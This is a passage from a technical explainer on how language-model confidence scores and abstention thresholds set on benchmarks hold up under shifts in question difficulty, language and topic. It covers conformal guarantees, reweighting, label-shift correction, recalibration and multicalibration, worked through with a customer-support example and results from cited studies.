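|---|---|---|---|
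| Half 90%, half 50% | 90% and 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Half 80%, half 60% | 80% and 60% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Half 90%, half 50% | 80% and 60% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

AUROC falls to 0.62 in both of the last two rows. When the expected value also falls, the customers' questions are more alike in difficulty and the scores are as good as before. When the expected value stays at 0.74, the scores exaggerate the differences between answers. Measuring overconfidence would not reveal this problem, because mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

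The expected value is only meaningful if the scores are at least roughly calibrated. A raw logit gap is not a probability, and a model that gives nearly every answer 95% confidence will have a misleading $\bar{c}$. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, therefore adjust the predictions to the new patients first. For confidence scores, the company would use its graded sample to fit

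$$\text{logit}(p) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,\text{logit}(c), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that an answer with confidence $c$ is correct. It would then put the adjusted scores into the formula for the expected AUROC. If $\gamma_1$ is below 1, the original scores were too spread out. In the last row of the table, the adjustment would turn 90% and 50% into 80% and 60%, and the expected AUROC would fall to 0.62. The company would then know that it needs to correct the scores' values, and that doing so won't improve their order.

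Adjusted values can also help when the company wants an AUROC for each topic but has few graded replies. van Klaveren and colleagues simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each. The ordinary AUROC had a typical error of 0.047 per hospital, so a difference of a few points between two hospitals could easily be chance. Estimating each hospital's adjustment partly from its own patients and partly from the pattern across all hospitals reduced the typical error to 0.028. However, this method makes hospitals with unusually high or low values look more average than they are, so a company that used it could underestimate how badly its confidence scores work on its worst topic.

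## What happens to a confidence threshold set on a benchmark

A threshold turns a confidence score into a decision, as in the software company's 90% rule, which passes low-confidence questions to a person. Other systems decline to answer such questions or pass them to a stronger model, and some block a message when it seems likely enough to be harmful. Developers usually choose the threshold from benchmark results, and software then applies it to every question.

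Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge \tau).$$

### Risk-coverage curves

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

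Researchers often use this area to compare confidence scores, but it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains, a score that ranks answers at random gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, and a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. With a perfect ranking, risk stays at zero until the system has accepted every right answer, which happens when coverage equals the accuracy $a$. Every further answer is wrong, so at coverage $x$ the risk is $(x-a)/x$, and the area is

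$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = \int_a^1 \frac{x-a}{x}\,dx = 1 - a + a\ln a.$$

| Accuracy | AURC, perfect ranking | AURC, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.094 | 0.400 |
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.050 |

A useless score on an easy benchmark therefore gets a better AURC than a perfect score on a hard one.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed subtracting the area for a perfect ranking, which gives the "excess" AURC. This doesn't remove the dependence on accuracy, because a random ranking has an excess of 0.306 in the first row and 0.049 in the second. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, suggest replacing risk with generalized risk, the share of all answers, accepted or not, that are both wrong and accepted. The area under the new curve is

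$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

which makes the role of accuracy explicit. With an AUROC of 0.8, the area is 0.128 at 60% accuracy and 0.011 at 95%. AUROC itself also changes with the spread of difficulty, so none of these areas will necessarily be the same for customers as for a benchmark.

### One threshold, three sets of answers

Suppose a threshold flags 70% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones for human review. In medical terms, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

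| | 60% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 95% accuracy, subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 280 of 400 | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 60 of 600 | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 120/660 = 18% | 15/870 = 1.7% | 30/885 = 3.4% |
| Share of flags that are justified | 280/340 = 82% | 35/130 = 27% | 20/115 = 17% |

The first two columns differ because of prevalence. Errors are rarer at 95% accuracy, but the threshold still catches the same proportion of them. The last two columns differ because of a spectrum effect. Errors are equally common in both, but those in the last column are harder to detect, and the threshold catches only 40% of them.

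If the company's benchmark resembles the second column and its customers' questions resemble the first, the error rate among automatic replies rises from 1.7% to 18%. The human agents would notice the extra work, because the number of flagged replies would rise from 130 to 340. The spectrum effect is harder to notice, because the number of flags falls from 130 to 115 while the number of wrong replies that reach customers doubles from 15 to 30. A manager who watched only the flags might conclude that the model had improved.

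### An early demonstration

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed SQuAD questions equally with questions from one of five other sets, which included questions about news articles and trivia. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other sets.

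To keep 80% of the accepted answers correct on these mixtures, the system could accept only 48% of all answers. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict errors from the first model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. They trained it on SQuAD and one of the other sets, but never the one used in the test. With this second model, the system could accept 56% of answers at 80% accuracy, compared with 75% for a perfect ranking.

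The second model helped most when the questions came from a mix of datasets. When they all came from one dataset, whether SQuAD or another, the original probabilities worked about as well. The main problem was using a single threshold for familiar and unfamiliar questions, because a probability of 0.6 was not equally reliable for both. Some of the apparent overconfidence also came from strict grading. In a sample of confident answers to trivia questions that were marked wrong, 62% were valid alternatives or extracts slightly longer or shorter than the official answer.

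### Thresholds with a guarantee

The company could choose the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted benchmark answers are wrong. But if it has graded only a few hundred answers, that error rate could be low by luck. Conformal calibration adds a safety margin that guarantees a chosen error rate, provided the calibration questions and the new questions come from the same distribution.

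Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed such a method for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ graded judgements, of which $k$ are wrong, and the target error rate is $\alpha$. The threshold passes if

$$k + 1 \le \alpha m.$$

The accepted judgements must meet the target even with one extra mistake, to allow for the worst case on the next question. With a 10% target and 200 accepted judgements, at most 19 may be wrong. SCOPE then uses the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

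The guarantee doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated. If they are poor, the method accepts fewer judgements. But the guarantee limits only the average error rate, so the rate can exceed 10% on a particular type of question. It also requires the graded and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A benchmark and a stream of customer questions rarely meet this condition.

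### Moving a guaranteed threshold to another benchmark

Badshah and colleagues tested what happens without exchangeability. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to judge 2,000 pairs of answers from each of three benchmarks. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the human preference. RewardBench was the easiest, with 81% to 89% of judgements correct, compared with 74% to 81% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The target error rate was 10%.

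| Threshold set on | Threshold used on | Error rate among accepted judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark | The same benchmark | 9.8% to 10.0% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena | 14.9% to 20.3% |
| MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 3.5% to 6.7% |
| MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena | The other of these two | 7.9% to 12.2% |

The highest error rate among accepted judgements, 20.3%, was for Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena. This judge was wrong on only 10.6% of all RewardBench pairs, so a threshold that rejected 2% of them was enough to meet the target. The same threshold also rejected only 2% of pairs on Chatbot Arena, where it barely reduced the error rate from the 20.8% for all judgements. If a model nearly meets the target on a benchmark without a threshold, a threshold set on that benchmark can therefore give almost no protection against errors elsewhere.

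A threshold set on one benchmark rejects more judgements than necessary when it is applied to an easier one. With the threshold set on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 67% of RewardBench pairs, although it could have accepted 98% and still met the target.

The published figures also make it possible to roughly separate the effect of more frequent errors (prevalence) from that of errors that are harder to detect (spectrum). For the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, they imply that the RewardBench threshold rejected about 24% of wrong judgements on RewardBench, 26% on MT-Bench and 17% on Chatbot Arena. The threshold therefore failed on MT-Bench almost entirely because the judge made errors about twice as often there as on RewardBench. On Chatbot Arena, errors were both more common and harder to detect than on RewardBench.

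Thresholds transferred better between similar benchmarks, though three of the four judges slightly exceeded the target when a threshold set on Chatbot Arena was used on MT-Bench. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also reports that thresholds transferred fairly well between two benchmarks of long factual answers. Thresholds set on LongFact kept risk broadly close to the targets on FactScore, though less closely than on LongFact itself.

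### Changing only the proportions

The benchmarks in the SCOPE experiment differ in more than difficulty. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) used a single benchmark of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions and changed the proportions of easy and hard ones. It set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix that was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy.

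Their conformal method is meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% with 95% probability, so the rate should exceed 10% in no more than 5% of trials. The table shows how often the rate exceeded 10%.

| Model | Same mix | More hard questions, by the model's own confidence | More hard questions, by another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
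| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

Even with the same mix, the thresholds failed more often than promised, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the small calibration sets. When a model's own confidence defines difficulty, adding hard questions is the same as adding low-confidence answers. The last column avoids this by using another model's confidence to define difficulty, and the thresholds still failed often.

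These failures were modest. When the models' own confidence defined difficulty, the average error rate stayed just within the target, at 9.9% for Qwen3-4B. This mild shift mostly used up the safety margin, and a larger shift could cause larger failures.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions largely solved the problem. The error rate then exceeded 10% in at most 2% of trials for Qwen and Llama, and in 7% or 11% for Gemma, depending on the definition of difficulty. But the company would need to sort each customer's question by difficulty without knowing the right answer. Coverage would also be lower. In a test with no shift, a stricter version that guarantees the target in every group at once reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 48%.

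A threshold can also fail on the same kind of questions if the prompt changes. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold with their default prompt and then asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

### Easy and hard medical images

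A fixed confidence threshold could determine when a medical model offers a doctor a second opinion. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, simulated this with two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They retrained both models on an easy question set to improve their confidence scores, then applied a threshold of 6 to that set and to two harder ones. They chose this threshold as an illustration and did not tune it on the easy set.

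On the hardest set, the original models answered 24% and 20% of the questions correctly. The threshold stopped almost none of their errors, so they gave 76 and 80 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, compared with 25 and 20 for the retrained models. On the easy set, the retrained models gave 3 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, and 71 and 45 correct ones.

Retraining taught the models to make fewer recommendations on hard cases, which clearly reduced the number of wrong ones per 100 cases. That count corresponds to generalized risk, but a doctor who receives a recommendation needs to know the risk among the recommendations the model makes. On the hardest set, the retrained models' AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.49, so their confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Probably about three quarters or more of the recommendations they still made were wrong, compared with about one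 in twenty on the easy set.

### The same questions in other languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested confidence thresholds across languages in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They studied 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each option in tasks such as choosing a software tool or detecting harmful requests. For each model, they found the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages.

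Average accuracy among the accepted answers fell to 92.6%. In Tamil it fell to 90.0%, doubling the error rate. The threshold rejected more answers in Tamil, where coverage was 80% compared with 85% in English, but not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy. Across all answers, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In the formula for the hard-easy effect, this makes $s$ about 0.5.

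The true losses may be larger, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. When Du and colleagues compared such translations with human ones, the decision models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. A company that tests its threshold on machine-translated questions could therefore underestimate the error rate among customers who write in their own language.

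### Setting the threshold again

A company can set a new threshold using graded examples from the new population, and it may not need many. When Du and colleagues set new thresholds using 50 graded questions per language, accuracy on other questions in those languages was 93.7%. It rose to 94.7% with 200 questions per language and 94.9% with 500, almost the original target.

A formal guarantee on a threshold's error rate requires a minimum number of graded examples. Salem and colleagues could not certify any threshold for a 10% error rate with only 25 graded questions. Even if all 25 answers are right, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/25}$, or about 11%. Weighted conformal methods try to reuse benchmark results by correcting for the difference between the mix of questions in the benchmark and the mix in real use.

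A new threshold also can't restore the old coverage if the model now makes more errors or its confidence separates them less well from correct answers. In Tamil, the decision models' AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.895 in English. Setting the threshold to restore 95% accuracy reduced coverage to 73% across the other languages and to 60% in Tamil. If the company used such a model to answer customers, it would have to pass 40% of its Tamil questions to human agents, compared with 15% of its English ones.

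## Reweighting and recalibrating benchmark results for a target population

The software company has thousands of graded benchmark answers but, at first, no graded replies to customers. It can still try to estimate how well calibrated the model would be with customers by giving more weight to benchmark questions that resemble the customers' questions. If the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, the company first has to measure difficulty the same way in both.

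### Measuring difficulty

One option is to have support agents rate the difficulty of a shuffled mix of benchmark and customer questions, without knowing where each came from. They don't need the correct answers to do this, which matters because the customer questions have no answer key. But the questions people find hard aren't always the ones models get wrong.

A common alternative is to measure a problem's difficulty by the share of a group of models that get it wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, did this with eight open models on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The rank correlation between this measure and human-derived difficulty labels was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

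Difficulty estimates also depend on the choice of models. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. Some of that disagreement is noise, since an error rate based on four models has only five possible values. But using more models doesn't solve every problem. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* measured the difficulty of English questions with up to 5,226 models from a public leaderboard. On one benchmark, accuracy in English and accuracy in African languages had a correlation of only 0.35 across questions, so a question's difficulty in English was a poor guide to its difficulty in translation.

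Error rates are also hard to compare if different models answered different questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. Its one-parameter version, the Rasch model, is

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on the same question. Their error rates differ, but the estimate of $b_i$ should not depend on which of them was tested. The price is an assumption that all models find the questions hard in the same order, which fails if one model is weak at arithmetic and another at recalling facts.

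Defining difficulty by the tested model's own errors is circular. If a question is "hard" whenever the model gets it wrong, accuracy is 0% on hard questions and 100% on easy ones by definition, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly overconfident on the hard ones. The company would also need to know what share of customers' questions are hard, which is the error rate it is trying to estimate. Bao and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the model whose confidence they are studying when they calculate difficulty.

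Even then, an error rate requires right answers, so the company can't calculate it for ungraded customer questions. It can still measure answer instability, which is how much a model's answers vary across versions of the same question. Bao and colleagues asked a model seven versions of each problem with the same meaning, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers disagreed. On average, this instability had a correlation of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC with the other models' error rate. The correlation remained positive among problems that the tested model had answered correctly. Solution length correlated about as strongly with the error rate (0.57 and 0.49) and requires no extra answers, while the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions correlated much more weakly (0.24 and 0.26). These results are for mathematics,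 and a reply's length in customer service may depend more on the company's instructions than on the question.

### Reweighting the easy and hard questions

In the earlier example, the model gives every answer 90% confidence, and customers ask three hard questions for every easy one, the reverse of the benchmark's ratio.

The company measures how difficult the questions are in the graded benchmark and in a sample of customers' questions, which it doesn't have to grade. It then divides each difficulty group's share of the customer sample by its share of the benchmark.

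| | Share of benchmark | Share of customers' questions | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 25% | 1/3 | 95% |
| Hard | 25% | 75% | 3 | 75% |

Each benchmark answer counts as many times as its weight, so the estimated accuracy among customers is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 3 \times 75\% = 80\%.$$

That is the true figure, and the company has found it without grading any replies to customers. It can use the same weights to recalculate the ECE, the Brier score or AUROC. For AUROC, it weights each pair of answers by the product of their two weights.

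Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few answers. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 graded answers, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,333, so the effective sample size is about 429. The margin of error on an accuracy of 80% grows from 2.5 percentage points to nearly 4. If only 5% of the benchmark were hard, each hard question would need a weight of 15, and the effective sample size would be about 88.

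Errors in the difficulty measure do more damage. Suppose the measure randomly puts one in five questions from each population in the wrong group. The benchmark now seems to be 65% easy instead of 75%, and customers' questions 35% easy instead of 25%. Each group also contains some questions that belong in the other, so accuracy is about 93% in the "easy" group and 84% in the "hard" group. The weighted estimate is 87%, which corrects only 3 of the 10 points of error. In this benchmark, a measure with this error rate has a correlation of 0.54 with true difficulty, about as high as the correlations Bao and colleagues found. The company should therefore expect reweighting by such a measure to correct for much less than the full shift.

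### Weights from a classifier

Difficulty is only one way in which customers' questions can differ. The general weight for a question $x$ is the ratio of its probability among customers to its probability in the benchmark:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_B(x)}$$

If each question has the same chance of a correct answer on the benchmark as among customers (covariate shift), the benchmark average of any loss, computed with these weights, equals its average among customers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states this as a theorem for the scores of language models that judge answers.

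Nobody knows these probabilities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The company mixes equal numbers of benchmark and customer questions and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a benchmark question a probability $p$ of coming from a customer, that question's weight is $p/(1-p)$. A question with $p = 75\%$ gets a weight of 3, and one with $p = 25\%$ gets 1/3, as in the example.

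Reweighting cannot make up for types of questions that the benchmark lacks. Suppose a fifth of customers' questions are about their own bills and the benchmark has no such questions. If the weighted accuracy on everything else is 80%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 64%, if the model gets every billing question wrong, to 84%, if it gets every one right. Adding more questions of the existing kinds would not narrow that range.

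The effective sample size may not reveal how much the benchmark questions differ from the target questions. When Afrin and Shihab tried to transfer confidence adjustments between real benchmarks, their classifier could typically separate the two sets of questions perfectly. Yet the typical effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, because the weights were nearly equal. Presumably, the classifier rated all 24 questions as about equally unlike the new ones. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the classifier also does poorly at separating the two populations.

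### Correcting for label shift

If right and wrong answers each keep their distribution of confidence (label shift), Bayes' rule can correct every score once the company knows the model's new overall accuracy $a'$. It can estimate $a'$ from the share $q$ of customer replies that fall below a confidence threshold. If the threshold catches a share Se of wrong answers and passes a share Sp of right ones, then

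$$q = \text{Se}\,(1-a') + (1-\text{Sp})\,a', \qquad \text{so} \qquad a' = \frac{\text{Se} - q}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

The threshold in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, flagged 130 of 1,000 answers on the benchmark and 340 of 1,000 replies to customers. For these replies, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.36/0.60, or 60%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) applies the same idea to any number of classes. The method works even if the scores are biased or uncalibrated, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the predictor assigns each label to examples of each true class. With two classes, it is invertible unless Se + Sp equals 1. In that case, the threshold would flag right and wrong answers equally often, so the number of flags could not be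 used to estimate accuracy.

An older method estimates $a'$ from the scores. It starts with a guess, corrects every score with Bayes' rule, takes the mean of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found this very effective, provided the scores are first calibrated on the original data.

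Both methods fail if customers' questions lead to errors that are harder to detect. With the subtler errors in that example, the threshold caught only 40% of wrong answers and flagged 115 of 1,000 answers. Applied to those 115 flags, the formula would give an accuracy of 97.5% instead of the true 95%, missing half of the errors.

The same ungraded replies can also support very different accuracy estimates. On the benchmark with 95% accuracy, 73% of flagged answers and 98% of accepted ones were right. If the company assumes that both rates hold for customers, 340 flags imply an overall accuracy of about 90%. If it assumes label shift instead, the estimate is 60%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares two ways of estimating how common a class is in a new population, each correct only under its own assumption about what stays stable.

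No method can determine from ungraded data alone how often a model's answers are right in the target population. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two populations in which every question and every score looks the same, but 25% of answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only ungraded data must give both populations the same corrected score, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

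### Which correction fits which shift

Afrin and Shihab tested these corrections on language models that judged whether an answer was correct and gave a probability. They fitted an adjustment to the judges' probabilities using graded examples from one population, then applied it to another. In four of the tests, they built the shift from real judgements, so they knew exactly what had changed. The table shows the average Brier score in the new population, where lower is better. The correction is weighting, except under label shift, where it is repeated use of Bayes' rule.

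| Change between populations | No correction | Estimated correction | Correction with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Change in the relation between score and accuracy | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of benchmark | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

Weighting worked very well in the first row, but that test was designed so that weights would matter. Under the mild covariate shift, the original adjustment already fitted the new population. Neither kind of correction is meant for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and weighting, as expected, did not help there.

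The last row is the closest to the company's problem. It averages 448 transfers between eight kinds of task, such as school mathematics, summarization and coding. Weighting made no difference, and the label-shift correction gave slightly worse scores on average than no adjustment. The populations in these tests probably differ more than a customer-service benchmark and real customers would. Each task also had only 40 questions, so the results of individual transfers were noisy.

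### Recalibrating on a few graded answers

If the company can grade some replies to customers, it can fit a new adjustment directly. One option is Platt scaling, the adjustment with $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ from the calculation of expected AUROC. Temperature scaling has only one parameter:

$$\text{logit}(c') = \frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 50%. Afrin and Shihab compared adjustments fitted to 24 graded answers from the old population with adjustments fitted to 16 graded answers from the new population.

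| Adjustment | Graded answers from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | Old population | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | Old population | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | New population | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | New population | −0.171 | 9% |

The Platt adjustment fitted to the old population became harmful on average with four stronger judges and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models' scores were better before adjustment, so a poor adjustment could do more damage. An adjustment fitted to 16 new answers still helped them.

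Such a small sample was enough because the raw scores were so poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39. Sixteen answers can estimate an accuracy of 80% only to within about 20 points, so the company could not use them to correct an overconfidence of 5 points. Temperature scaling probably did better because it has only one parameter, which makes it less likely to overfit a small sample. But it can't move a score across 50%, so it can't correct answers that have 90% confidence but are right only 40% of the time. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that temperature scaling was not enough for medical images when the frequency of diseases changed, whereas a more flexible adjustment that accounted for the new frequencies worked consistently.

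Neither adjustment improves the order of the scores, as long as $\gamma_1$ is positive. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Platt scaling for each African language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the models could then answer only 7.5% of the African-language questions in one benchmark while keeping their error rate as low as in English, compared with 7.6% before the adjustment. With perfectly ordered scores, they could have answered about 51%.

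Recalibration can also change how many judgements an existing threshold accepts. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, software accepted every judgement with a probability of at least 50%. After a Platt adjustment fitted to other tasks, it accepted 37% of judgements instead of 74%, and the average cost of its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728, even though such adjustments had improved the Brier score. If the company recalibrates its model, it should check how many replies its 90% rule now sends.

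### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the conformal guarantee to a new mix of inputs by weighting the graded examples. When a new question $x$ arrives, graded question $i$ gets the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total weight. The new question gets the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large, to be safe.

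One study tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The method predicted a range for each noise level, and the ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without weights, they did so 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test data. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. The weighted results varied more from trial to trial than results without a shift, entirely because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

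The guarantee holds only under covariate shift and with correct weights. It also becomes useless if the new question is very unlike the graded ones. If the new question carries more than 10% of the total weight, a method with a 90% target must return an unlimited range. The equivalent for a system that accepts or rejects answers is to send the question to a person.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested reweighting on medical answers from language models. It used an automatic factuality score to put easy questions in the graded set and hard ones in the test set. A classifier then estimated the weights from summaries of the same kind of score and from the lengths of the prompt and response. Reweighting reduced the effect of the shift between the two sets, but the weights were easier to estimate than they would be in practice, because a company would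 not know in advance which measurement captures the difference between its benchmark and its customers' questions.

### Calibration within many overlapping groups

All of these corrections target one population, so the company has to repeat them whenever its customers change. Multicalibration is meant to keep scores calibrated across many different mixes of questions. It requires calibration at every confidence level within each of many groups, which can overlap. An unusually long question in Spanish about an account, for example, belongs to three groups.

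Fedorova and colleagues measure the error of a score $f$ in a group $g$ as

$$K(f,g) = \sum_v P(f = v \mid g)\,\bigl(v - P(\text{correct} \mid f = v, g)\bigr)^2,$$

the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in that group. The basic algorithm looks for the combination of group and confidence level whose correction would lower the Brier score most. It replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group's error is small enough.

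In the example with easy and hard questions, every answer starts with a confidence score of 90%. Correcting the scores on the hard questions would lower the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0056, and correcting those on the easy ones would lower it by 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.0019. The algorithm therefore changes the hard scores to 75% first and then the easy ones to 95%. The total improvement is 0.0075, which equals the grouping loss in the original scores. The new scores are calibrated for any mix of these easy and hard questions.

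The protection extends to populations that nobody has seen yet. Mean overconfidence among customers is the weighted average $\mathbb{E}_B[w(x)(c-y)]$ over the benchmark. Suppose that the weights can be written as a sum over the groups, $w(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g\, g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is 1 for questions in group $g$ and 0 for the rest. Then

$$O_T = \sum_g \lambda_g\, P_B(g)\, O_g,$$

where $P_B(g)$ is the group's share of the benchmark and $O_g$ is its overconfidence there. If $O_g$ is zero in every group, $O_T$ is zero too, whatever the values of $\lambda_g$. Multicalibration makes the same argument work at each confidence level separately.

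Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022, which they call universal adaptability. As *HappyMap* (2023) explains it, a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of weights estimates an average in a new population about as well as the best weights in that class would. The developer doesn't need any data from the new population. The estimate is guaranteed to be good if the true weights belong to the class. Otherwise, the error can grow with the distance between the true weights and the nearest ones in the class. The same distance appears in a similar theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026).

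The choice of groups therefore determines which changes in the mix of questions the scores are protected against. If the company uses account questions and Spanish questions as its two groups, the scores are protected against an increase in either, but not against an increase in Spanish account questions alone unless that combination is also a group.

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to estimating how common something is in a population. The company does this kind of estimation when it uses the average confidence of its replies to estimate how many are right. The standard corrections rely on a classifier's error rates staying the same across populations. In a simulation of covariate shift, their bias grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimate stayed almost unbiased. Multicalibration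 also substantially reduced bias when Linder and colleagues estimated employment across US states and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They caution that the graded data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ, so multicalibration needs overlap just as weighting does.

Companies don't have to think of every group themselves. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four benchmarks, adding these groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score on held-out questions by 4.5% to 15.0%. Using only the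 reasoning groups also made the scores better calibrated across topics than ordinary recalibration did, although the algorithm wasn't given the topics.

Under Fedorova and colleagues' definition, the permitted squared error for a group is $\alpha/P(g)$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the benchmark, so smaller groups can have larger errors. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group that makes up half of the benchmark can have a typical gap of about 4 points between confidence and accuracy, but a group that makes up 1% can have a gap of about 32. If a new product turns that 1% into a third of all customer questions, the scores could be badly wrong even though they passed the test. The company can set a stricter limit for groups it expects to grow, but it will then need more graded answers from those groups.

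Ordinary multicalibration also assumes that the chance of a correct answer to a given question is the same in the benchmark and the target population. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to some changes in that chance by defining groups by outcomes as well as inputs. The developer still has to anticipate the kind of change.

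## Measuring calibration on a sample of real traffic

Every correction of benchmark results assumes that something stays the same between the benchmark and real use. Once its model is answering customers, the software company can avoid that assumption by grading a random sample of the replies. The sample has the customers' mix of questions, along with their long complaints and missing screenshots, and differs from the full traffic only by chance.

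### Drawing and grading the sample

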